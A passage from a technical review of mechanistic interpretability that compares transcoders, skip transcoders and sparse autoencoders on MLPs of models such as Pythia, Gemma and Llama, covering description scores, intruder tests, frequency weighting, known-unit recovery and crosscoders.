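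The linear path helps because so few latents are active. As long as the same k latents stay active, a change in x can affect a plain transcoder's output only through their k encoder directions, so the transcoder acts as a linear map of rank at most k. A ReLU MLP also acts as a linear map wherever the same neurons stay active, but that map has relatively high rank.

Suppose an MLP in Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, halves its input x and occasionally adds a few specific terms. ReLU passes only positive values, so the direct way for a transcoder to reproduce ½x is to use two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values. That takes 4,608 latents, with about 2,304 active on every token, but the transcoder is allowed only 32 active latents per token. A skip transcoder can set W_skip to half the identity matrix and use all 32 active latents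 for the specific terms.

The skip path has no latents, so a skip transcoder's interpretability score covers only the sparse part, while its loss increase reflects both parts. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of the skip path's matrix, W_skip, to future work. They suggest that a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its main input and output directions, might make W_skip easier to interpret.

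### The 2025 comparison

Paulo and colleagues trained autoencoders, transcoders and skip transcoders on the MLPs of Pythia-160M. They report results for only autoencoders and skip transcoders on Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. All the dictionaries used TopK and learned to predict the MLP's output with a squared-error loss. Each trained on 8 billion tokens, from the Pile for the Pythia models and from RedPajama v2, a web corpus, for the others. The experiments covered k values of 32, 64 and 128 and widths from 32,768 to 131,072.

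The researchers scored latents with the 2024 pipeline described earlier, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. For each latent, the explainer was given 40 passages, four from each tenth of the latent's activation range. Detection and fuzzing were run on 500 latents per dictionary, each tested on 50 passages in which it fired and 50 in which it did not. Simulation takes more compute, so they scored only 50 latents that way and used only the 50 passages in which each one fired.

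In the results table, fuzzing and detection scores are percentages, and random guessing would give 50. Loss increase is the percentage rise in the language model's prediction loss. The dash marks an unreported simulation score.

| Model, width, k | Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, 32 | Autoencoder | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
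| Pythia-160M, 32,768, 32 | Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, 32 | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, 64 | Autoencoder | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, 64 | Transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | – | 1.46 |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768, 64 | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M, 65,536, 32 | Autoencoder | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
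| Pythia-410M, 65,536, 32 | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,072, 32 | Autoencoder | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 131,072, 32 | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072, 32 | Autoencoder | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072, 32 | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The skip transcoder has a higher score and a lower loss increase than the autoencoder in all five comparisons. On Pythia-160M at k = 32, it scores 11.8 points higher on fuzzing and 10.7 higher on detection. These differences are nearly half the roughly 25 points that separate a typical trained latent from a latent with a random description. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 16 points, as estimated earlier, the margin of error on a difference between two dictionaries is about ±2 points, so the choice of latents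 cannot explain the Pythia results.

Sparsity cannot explain the higher scores either. The skip transcoder with k = 64 scores 12.3 points higher on fuzzing than the autoencoder with k = 32, even though it has twice as many active latents. This result is therefore stronger than the comparisons in which a new autoencoder design scored higher only when its L0 was lower.

The gap is smallest on Gemma 2 2B, at 4.1 points for fuzzing and 3.8 for detection, but this is still about twice the margin of error. The simulation gain of 0.09 is less certain, because with 50 latents and a standard deviation of 0.25, its margin of error would be about ±0.10.

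The reason the gap shrinks is unclear because several things change along with the model. The Gemma dictionaries are four times as wide as the Pythia-160M ones, so at k = 32 their average latent fires a quarter as often, which tends to make latents easier to describe and test. The training text also differs. Gemma and Llama have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input, while a transcoder latent applies a threshold to one projection, so a transcoder may imitate a gated MLP less naturally. The results suggest smaller gains on current models than on Pythia, but four models are too few to establish a trend with size.

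Most of the gain on Pythia-160M appears without the skip connection. The plain transcoder beats the autoencoder by 10.8 points on fuzzing at k = 32, and the skip connection adds another 1.0. Across both values of k and both tests, it adds between 1.0 and 3.6 points. The larger differences exceed the margin of error, so the linear skip connection may improve descriptions slightly, perhaps by capturing diffuse patterns that would otherwise occupy latents. Paulo and colleagues more cautiously describe the skip connection as having no effect on interpretability.

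There is no plain transcoder result for Gemma. If the skip connection added as much there as on Pythia-160M, a plain transcoder would beat the autoencoder by roughly 0 to 3 points, which would be hard to distinguish from no difference.

The skip connection has a much clearer effect on the loss increase. The plain transcoder increases loss more than the autoencoder does at both values of k, so only the skip version beats the autoencoder on both interpretability and loss. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), a later study of dictionaries whose latents are either on or off, focuses on skip transcoders partly for this reason.

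When k goes from 32 to 64, the plain transcoder's loss increase rises from 1.23% to 1.46%, while it falls for the other two kinds of dictionary. This is unexpected, because a transcoder with more active latents should be able to approximate the MLP at least as well. One of the plain transcoders may have trained badly.

### Possible reasons for the higher scores

Paulo and colleagues divided the passages in which each latent fired into ten groups by activation strength. For all three kinds of dictionary, the scorer made more mistakes on weaker activations, but its accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders and skip transcoders. It also produced fewer false positives for them, which are passages it wrongly expected to activate the latent. Scores varied less among transcoder latents than among autoencoder latents, so the higher average does not come from a few excellent latents.

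These findings show where the extra points come from, but not why transcoder latents are easier to describe. The score averages accuracy on activating and silent passages, so a gain of 11.8 points means the two accuracies rose by a combined 23.6 points.

A description that fits strong activations but fails on weak ones suggests that the latent has one clear main cause and other, unrelated ones. A description that wrongly matches random passages is probably too broad or vague, which can happen when the explainer tries to cover several unrelated patterns. Both problems would arise if autoencoder latents more often combined different causes, like the latent for French novels and English contracts. The activation rule cannot explain the difference, because all three kinds of dictionary use TopK.

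Korznikov and colleagues argue that the training target might matter because an autoencoder can reach a low error with any set of directions that compresses the MLP's outputs well. A transcoder's directions also have to reproduce how the MLP responds to its inputs, which rules out some sets that compress well but are unrelated to what the MLP computes. In a small language model whose MLP units are known, they found that transcoders recovered those units better than autoencoders did. This supports their argument, though latents that recover a model's units may still be hard to describe.

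Another possible reason is that transcoders copy individual neurons that already have a fairly clear meaning. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin, who also worked on the 2025 comparison, and Piotrowski looked for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely matched a single neuron's. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such latents usually made up a small part of the dictionary but a large share of its activity. In one transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, for example, they were 8.9% of the latents and 63.8% of the activations. They typically fired on about a third as many tokens as the matching neurons, so a transcoder may keep a neuron's clearest cases and drop the rest.

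Latents that copy neurons probably explain only a small part of the gap. In a TopK transcoder with about 262,000 latents on Gemma 3 4B, 5.4% of the latents matched a neuron. Even if these scored 20 points higher than the rest, they would raise the average of a random sample by only about one point. The share was 25% in a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, so the effect could reach five points in smaller transcoders.

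Autoencoders trained on the MLP's output also learn latents that match neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one at the same place with the same k and the wider dictionary's 262,144 latents. About 4.4% of its latents matched a neuron's output direction, and these made up 19.2% of its activations, compared with 19.6% in the transcoder. The comparison is inexact because they used a looser similarity threshold for the autoencoder, 0.5 instead of 0.7. Still, the figures give little reason to think transcoders score higher mainly because they contain more neurons.

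SAEBench results are mixed, so transcoder latents do not appear to be cleaner in every way. On Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder did better at sparse probing in all three layers for which Paulo and colleagues report both results, by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. The skip transcoder had less absorption in three of four Gemma layers but more in six of eight Llama layers. The absorption results are noisy, and the researchers did not expect transcoders to reduce absorption. Sparse probing is a somewhat unfair test because it rewards information about the text that an MLP may not need for its computation.

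### The missing control

A latent's description score depends on where the latent fires, which depends only on its encoder. The autoencoder's encoder reads the MLP's output, while the transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input. The two dictionaries therefore differ in both what their latents read and what they compute. An autoencoder trained on the MLP's input would help separate these differences.

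| Dictionary | Reads | Predicts | In the 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the MLP's output | y | y | Yes |
| Transcoder | x | y | Yes |
| Autoencoder on the MLP's input | x | x | No |

The MLP's input could well be easier to describe than its output. The input comes from the residual stream, which contains information about the current token and the results of all earlier layers, while the output contains only what one layer adds. On Pythia-160M at k = 32, the autoencoder on the output scored 74.6 on fuzzing and the plain transcoder scored 85.4. If an autoencoder on the input also scored about 85, nearly all the gain would come from encoding the input. If it scored about 75, the gain would have to come from predicting the output.

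To address this problem, Dunefsky and colleagues compared their transcoder with an autoencoder on the MLP's input, whose encoder reads the same vectors. In a small blind human test, the two were about equally interpretable. This result fits the idea that much of the gain in automated scores comes from where a dictionary reads, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for transcoders.

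The cause of the gain may not matter to someone choosing between a skip transcoder and an autoencoder on the MLP's output. But it does matter for the claim that learning a computation produces clearer latents than learning a representation, and for the researchers' broader advice to train transcoders on MLPs instead of autoencoders on the residual stream. They argue that residual-stream autoencoders in neighbouring layers learn very similar latents, which wastes training, but their table has no scores for such autoencoders. The residual stream is much closer to the MLP's input than to its output, so the gain over an output autoencoder is weak evidence of how a transcoder would compare with a residual-stream autoencoder.

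### Firing rates, baselines and repeated runs

The two kinds of dictionary have the same k and width, so if they also have the same number of living latents, those latents fire equally often on average. With 32 of 32,768 latents active, each latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens on average. If half of an autoencoder's latents were dead, the living ones would fire on about 0.2% of tokens and would probably be harder to describe. Paulo and colleagues used no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents and do not report how many there were. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI results in which up to 90% of the latents in very wide TopK autoencoders died without such measures, so the number of dead latents could differ greatly between the two kinds of dictionary.

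Paulo and colleagues also report, in an appendix, that transcoders had fewer latents that fired very often and more that fired rarely than autoencoders did, although their main text describes the differences as insignificant. A random sample of transcoder latents would then contain more rare ones, which tend to score higher. The same problem arose with HierarchicalTopK, and weighting scores by firing rate would again be a useful check. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* plots fuzzing scores for skip transcoders with and without this weighting, but the 2025 comparison gives only unweighted averages. Another check would be to compare transcoder and autoencoder latents that fire equally often.

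The quality of the autoencoders is also a concern, especially on Gemma 2 2B. In the four Gemma layers tested, the autoencoders explained only 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance in the MLP's output, while the skip transcoders explained 67.1% to 81.7%. The Pythia-160M autoencoders explained at least 75.9% in every layer tested. Training the Gemma autoencoders may have gone wrong, or their settings may have been a poor fit for that model.

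The weak baseline could make the transcoder's advantage look too large or too small. Despite its poor reconstruction, the Gemma autoencoder had the highest fuzzing and detection scores of any autoencoder in the table, possibly because it represented only the patterns that were easiest to find and describe. A better autoencoder could score higher because its latents were cleaner, or lower because it also had to represent more difficult patterns. Scoring the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which cover every MLP in Gemma 2 2B, would be a simple way to find out.

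Changing how an autoencoder is trained can move its score by as much as the transcoder gap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes how autoencoders handle massive activations, the few values in a model's activations that are far larger than the rest. On Pythia-1.4B, the average AUC of the 100 most important latents rose from 0.551 to 0.732 with Qwen2.5-32B as explainer and a Mistral model as scorer, and from 0.669 to 0.743 with the roles swapped. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores fell. Each result comes from one training run, but the Pythia scores rose by 7 to 18 points when only the autoencoder changed, which shows how much a comparison with transcoders can depend on the autoencoder used as the baseline.

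Paulo and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their results do not show how much scores change when only the random starting values differ. The individual latents would change. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of dictionaries with different random seeds, again with about 262,000 latents on Gemma 3 4B, only 7.8% of the transcoder latents and 4.8% of the autoencoder latents had a close match in the other run.

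An average over thousands of latents could be stable even if nearly all the latents differed between runs. The transcoder advantage also appears on four models and at several widths and values of k, which would be unlikely if it came from one lucky run. Repeated runs matter more for the smaller differences, such as the 4 points on Gemma and the 1 to 4 points from the skip connection.

### Which dictionary preserves the model's predictions better

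A high description score is less useful if the transcoder imitates the MLP badly, and findings differ on whether plain transcoders are more or less faithful than autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using ReLU encoders and a range of L1 penalties, and measured the loss increase on 3.2 million tokens. At a given L0, transcoders matched or beat MLP-output autoencoders, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size.

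Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a set of JumpReLU transcoders for Gemma Scope. In Gemma 2 2B, at equal L0, transcoders increased the loss more than autoencoders on the MLP's output did. They suggest four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may not work as well on larger models or on newer designs with gated MLPs.
- JumpReLU may improve autoencoders more than transcoders.
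- Either research group may have made an error in its code.
- Other details of training may have favoured autoencoders on Gemma or transcoders in the earlier study.

Differences in tuning are a particular concern. Dunefsky and colleagues tested several learning rates on transcoders and used the one they chose for autoencoders too, because they lacked the computing power for a separate search. They acknowledge that better-tuned autoencoders might have outperformed the transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders like their autoencoders, except that they left out two steps that assume the input and target are the same: initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and subtracting the decoder's bias from the input. The rest of the training method came from work on autoencoders.

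On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoders trained by Paulo and colleagues increased the loss more than their autoencoders did in five of the six layers reported, and by the same amount in the sixth. Pythia-160M is small and has no gated MLPs, and these dictionaries used TopK, so autoencoders can increase the loss less than transcoders without a large model, a gated MLP or JumpReLU. The most likely explanation is that newer training methods improved autoencoders more than transcoders, or that the autoencoders in the 2024 study were poorly tuned. Nobody has settled this by tuning both kinds of dictionary equally well on the same model.

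The comparison may also depend on the MLP. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model in which only eight neurons in each MLP can be active on a token. Transcoders reconstructed the output of one of its MLPs with about a quarter of the autoencoder's error. They also did better in every other setting tested, including ones where the transcoder's sparsity rule did not match the MLP's. This kind of MLP suits a transcoder unusually well because a few neurons produce its whole output. An ordinary MLP has many neurons active at once, so a plain transcoder with k = 32 must omit much of their combined effect.

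The skip connection can produce some of that effect. In the 2025 comparison, it reduced the plain transcoder's loss increase in every layer tested on Pythia-160M, and it brought the increase below the autoencoder's in all five comparisons in the main table. But on Llama 3.2 1B, the two dictionaries had the same rounded loss increase in three of eight layers, so the advantage is not equally clear in every layer.

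Reconstructing an MLP's output more accurately does not always preserve the model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced each MLP in several models with its most active neurons and a trained linear map on their output. The resulting predictions were closer to the original model's than those from transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Adding a skip path improved reconstruction but not the predictions.

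That result is consistent with the benefit Paulo and colleagues found on Pythia-160M. The neuron version already had a trained linear map before it received a skip path, and its training included a KL term that rewarded accurate predictions, whereas Paulo and colleagues trained only on reconstruction error. Brief fine-tuning with a KL term also helped Karvonen's autoencoders, so some of the neurons' advantage over transcoders may come from the training loss.

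## Tests of the transcoder result by other methods

Paulo and colleagues found that transcoder latents scored higher than autoencoder latents. They had a language model describe randomly chosen latents and test its own descriptions, then averaged the scores. Other studies change part of this procedure by using a human rater, dropping the written description, giving frequent latents more weight, or using a language model whose true units the researchers know. Only the studies with a human rater and those with known units compare transcoders and autoencoders directly.

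### A blind human comparison

Dunefsky and colleagues rated the interpretability of 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. For each latent, they collected the web passages that activated it most strongly. They shuffled the 100 latents, recorded whether each showed an interpretable pattern, and checked which dictionary each came from only after rating them all.

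| | Transcoder | Autoencoder on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable but context-free | 6 | 16 |

The transcoder led by three latents in 50, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The true difference could plausibly range from a 22-point lead for the transcoder to a 10-point lead for the autoencoder. Detecting a real 6-point difference reliably would take about 700 latents from each dictionary.

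In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer, so the MLP's input is the normalised residual stream from the start of the layer. The study therefore comes close to comparing transcoders with residual-stream autoencoders, which Paulo and colleagues advise replacing with transcoders but did not score. Its results give that advice little support, though the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for transcoders.

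The transcoder and the autoencoder differ most clearly in their share of context-free latents, which fire on a single token whatever surrounds it. These made up 15% of the transcoder's interpretable latents and 42% of the autoencoder's, a gap of 27 points with a margin of error of about 19 points. A latent for one token is easy to describe and test, so an input autoencoder might get a high automated score partly because many of its latents are simple.

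The rater saw only the strongest activations. This probably hid some of the transcoder's advantage, because descriptions of transcoder latents remained more accurate on weaker activations in the 2025 comparison.

### Picking the passage that does not belong

A bad description can lower the score of a clear latent. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids this with an intruder test that uses no description. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent at a similar strength and have the activating tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other latent but not this one, and has about the same number of random tokens marked. The judge has to pick the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over ten levels of activation strength.

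The invented latent for "the" in recipes scored poorly on simulation when the explainer wrote "instructions in cooking recipes". In the intruder test, the judge would see four recipes with "the" marked and one passage about something else, and could identify the intruder without describing the pattern. But the judge could also succeed by noticing only that the other four passages are recipes. The intruder usually comes from unrelated text, so the test seldom shows whether a latent stays inactive on very similar passages.

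Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from four TopK autoencoders trained on MLP outputs in SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. They chose correctly 64% of the time, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. Sufficiently capable language models gave similar scores. The correlation with human accuracy was 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, which chose correctly only 27% of the time.

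They also measured how closely intruder scores matched description-based scores for the same latents:

| Dictionary | Latents | Intruder judge | Correlation with fuzzing | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, SmolLM2-135M | 105 | Human | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Autoencoders, SmolLM2-135M | 105 | Language model | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Autoencoder, Gemma 2 9B | 50 | Language model | 0.83 | 0.67 |
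| Skip transcoder, Pythia-160M | 230 | Language model | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Fuzzing agreed better than detection in every case. This was also true in the 2025 version of the paper, where the correlation with human accuracy on 56 latents was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. One likely reason is that fuzzing and the intruder test both mark tokens, while detection does not. The transcoder's lead on fuzzing is therefore probably a better guide to what a person could recognise than its lead on detection.

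However, these correlations compare latents of the same kind, so they can't show which kind has the higher average score. If fuzzing gave every transcoder latent five extra points for a reason unrelated to interpretability, the correlation of 0.70 would not change. Paulo and Belrose's study supports fuzzing as a measure, but it does not report average intruder scores for the skip transcoder or a matching autoencoder, so it does not test whether transcoders are more interpretable.

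They could easily test whether the transcoder's advantage also appears on the intruder test. Their skip transcoder has the same width and k as one from the 2025 comparison, which scored 15 points higher on fuzzing than the autoencoder it was compared with. That gap is 30% of the range between guessing and a perfect score, and 30% of the same range on the intruder test would be 24 points. The spread of the human results suggests a standard deviation of roughly 33 points between latents. With 230 latents from each dictionary, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±6 points, so a 24-point gap would be obvious.

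Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper measure, which uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector. For a new passage that activates the latent, they compute

Δ₊ = (average similarity to other activating passages) − (average similarity to silent passages)

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They compute a matching difference for a new silent passage and combine the results into an AUC. The correlation with human intruder accuracy was only 0.42 at first but rose to 0.78 after they fine-tuned the embedding model.

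The embedding model was fine-tuned on passages from about 300 skip-transcoder latents that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. This training might make it favour transcoders, so it would be a poor choice for comparing them with autoencoders.

In another version of the intruder test, all five passages activated the latent, but one activated it at a different strength. If a latent responded to the same thing at every strength, the judge would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the passage with the weakest activation from four with the strongest 51% of the time, so at least some latents respond to different things when they fire weakly.

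### Weighting latents by how often they fire

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* tests whether latents become clearer if they cannot fire weakly. A binary skip transcoder computes

ŷ = W_dec B(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)) + W_skip x + b_dec

where B replaces every positive number with 1, so each latent is either on or off. The researchers compared binary skip transcoders with ordinary, continuous ones on SmolLM2-135M at several values of k, with three training runs for each design. They scored 100 latents from each of four layers, using 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent, and reported F1.

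Binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on unweighted average fuzzing scores in every layer and at every k. They often scored lower when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fired. The paper describes the continuous transcoders' lead after weighting as slight and gives both sets of scores only as plots.

If latent i has score sᵢ and fires on a share pᵢ of tokens, the frequency-weighted average is

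Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

An ordinary average gives the expected score of a latent chosen at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average gives the expected score of one chosen at random from those active on a piece of text.

The two averages differ here because binary transcoders had more latents that fired extremely often, and these tended to have low scores. In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. The researchers suspect that information once carried by weak activations moves into these very frequent latents.

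An ordinary average can obscure low-scoring latents that fire often, as an invented example shows. Suppose two dictionaries each have 32,768 latents, with 32 active per token. In dictionary A, 20 latents each fire on 40% of tokens and score 0.55, while the rest score 0.85. In dictionary B, every latent scores 0.82 and none fires very often.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Very frequent latents, as a share of the dictionary | 0.06% | 0% |
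| Their share of all activations | 25% | 0% |
| Ordinary average | 0.850 | 0.820 |
| Frequency-weighted average | 0.775 | 0.820 |

Like the high-frequency latents on Gemma 2 9B, the 20 frequent latents barely affect the ordinary average but lower the weighted average by 0.075.

A weighted average can be misleading if the latents are sampled uniformly, though. A uniform sample of 400 latents from dictionary A would contain none of the frequent ones about 78% of the time, and its weighted average would then be 0.85. If it contained one, that latent would get more than half the weight and the average would fall to about 0.68. Neither figure is close to the true 0.775. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they fire would solve this. If the researchers sampled uniformly, as is usual, their weighted scores are probably much noisier than their unweighted ones.

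Weighting does not always reverse the ranking. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a larger model, the binary transcoders stayed ahead on both tests, although the result comes from a single training run:

| Test (F1) | Average | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Ordinary | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing | Weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection | Ordinary | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection | Weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

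There is some evidence that firing rate is a sensible weight. The researchers sorted the latents of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and removed one group at a time. Each removal had a similar effect on the language model's loss, except for two groups with very high scores. Total firing therefore seems to be a fair guide to how much a group of latents matters to the model's predictions.

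The study compares binary with continuous dictionaries, so it does not directly test the transcoder result. Weighting reversed the study's ranking because the dictionaries with the higher ordinary average also had more very frequent latents. Paulo and colleagues saw no significant difference in firing rates between skip transcoders and autoencoders, so weighting is less likely to reverse the transcoders' lead. It could still change the size of the lead if frequent latents were harder to describe in one kind of dictionary than in the other.

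Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder latents matching a single MLP neuron fired, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents. A weighted score would therefore depend heavily on how clear those latents are.

### A language model with known units

No description score, weighted or not, can show whether a latent matches something the language model computes. Korznikov and colleagues trained a language model, the Sparse Transformer, in which they could check this. It has five layers, uses activation vectors with 256 dimensions and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of its MLPs computes

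y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

and has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on a token. Row i of V_in is neuron i's key, which determines when the neuron fires. Column i of V_out is its value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the output. The MLP's output is therefore a weighted sum of no more than eight known vectors.

These neurons are also easy to describe. GPT-4o mini described 100 of them and then classified 20 new passages for each, with an average accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Average accuracy was 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.667 for neurons in one with equally wide MLPs.

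Korznikov and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output autoencoders on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents. They measured reconstruction error relative to the size of the MLP's output, and recovery of the true value vectors by the mean-max cosine similarity

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)

where N is the number of neurons and dⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. For each true vector, this finds the most similar learned direction, then averages the similarities. Perfect recovery gives 1, and random directions would give about 0.24 at this size. The results are averages over three training runs.

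| Sparsity rule | Recovery, transcoder | Recovery, autoencoder | Error, transcoder | Error, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

The transcoder did better on both measures in every setting. Recovery scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.0002 across runs, so random starting values do not explain the gap. But every run used the same layer of the same small language model, and larger models trained on more varied text might give different results.

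Even the transcoder's recovery was far from perfect. Its average similarity of 0.709 for the value vectors could mean that it found about 62% of them exactly and did no better than chance on the rest, or that it found nearly all of them roughly. The keys matter more for descriptions, but the transcoder recovered them less well, with a similarity of 0.564 at k = 8.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the setting should suit an autoencoder, because every output is a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed set. However, the autoencoder must infer from y alone which of 8,192 neurons were active, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that a single-layer encoder cannot do this for every combination. The transcoder's encoder has an easier task, because each neuron's input is a linear function of x, which a single layer can reproduce exactly. This advantage remains when the sparsity rule changes, so some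 of the gap may come from the encoder's input rather than the training target. Giving the autoencoder a deeper encoder would help separate the two explanations.

Korznikov and colleagues test how well each dictionary recovers known units, but they report description scores only for the model's neurons, not for either dictionary's latents. A transcoder that recovered the neurons perfectly should also score about 0.866, but an autoencoder could learn different directions that are just as easy to describe.

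A transcoder can also learn a clear latent that matches nothing in the model. In an informal note, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a toy model that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

With ordinary data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two units for each coordinate. Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with the same vector p, which has 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed an extra latent that fired on p and output p. The toy model has no such unit, but using one latent in place of three reduces the sparsity penalty. In a language model, the equivalent might be a latent for a licence notice that appears thousands of times in the training data. Such a latent would be very easy to describe, even if the MLP did nothing special with the notice.

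Evidence from real models also suggests that clear latents need not match a model's units. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that represented each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the transcoder latent they selected fired on the phrase in its strongest example, while almost no neuron did. But the latents that did not match neurons varied more between training runs than those that did, and were worse at reproducing how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

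### What the four tests support together

The four tests make it more likely that transcoders have a real advantage over autoencoders on the MLP's output. Fuzzing scores, which show the advantage, largely agree with what people can recognise without a description. Transcoders are also much better at recovering known units, although that is different from being interpretable. But none of the four studies reproduces the interpretability gap with another method, so the estimate of its size still depends on the 2025 comparison.

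The evidence that transcoders have an advantage over autoencoders on the MLP's input is much weaker. The only direct comparison found a difference well within its margin of error, and the experiment with known units did not include such an autoencoder. A stronger test would run the intruder task on a transcoder and on autoencoders for both the MLP's input and its output, choosing latents in proportion to how often they fire.

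## Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

An autoencoder or transcoder works at one place in one language model. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders spread each latent over several layers, or over two models, so one latent can replace many similar ones in separate dictionaries. The published scores for these latents are high, but some come from easy tests, and few are compared with scores for another kind of dictionary.

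### Crosscoders across layers and models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. In the version for layers, the activation vector x_l of every layer l feeds one shared set of latents, which then reconstructs all the layers:

f = σ(Σ_l W_enc,l x_l + b_enc)

x̂_l = W_dec,l f + b_dec,l

Each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer.

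A crosscoder with a TopK or BatchTopK rule is an ordinary autoencoder on the concatenated vectors x_l, so the design gives no special reason to expect clearer latents. Any gain in interpretability would have to come from reading several layers at once or from not relearning the same latent at each layer.

The version for two models works the same way. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, average the pre-activations from models A and B:

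f = BatchTopK(½(W_enc,A x_A + W_enc,B x_B))

x̂_A = W_dec,A f

x̂_B = W_dec,B f

Researchers use this version to find what one model represents and the other does not. If d_A and d_B are a latent's decoder directions in the two models, its relative decoder norm is

‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A relative norm near 1 means the latent writes almost only to model A, and one near 0.5 means both models share it. Training favours shared latents because they reduce reconstruction error in both models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents with the highest relative norms for Llama averaged only 0.89.

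Their dedicated-feature crosscoder avoids this by dividing the latents into three groups before training. One group can read from and write to model A only, another model B only, and the third both. In the main experiments, each single-model group contained 5% of the latents.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute

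f_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{l' ≤ l} W_dec,l'→l f_l'

where ŷ_l is the predicted MLP output at layer l, and W_dec,l'→l contains the directions that latents from layer l' write there. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_l,i‖ f_l,i)

Here d_l,i is the concatenation of all the decoder directions of latent i in layer l, and c is a constant. Tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off near 1, so all strongly active latents receive nearly the same penalty.

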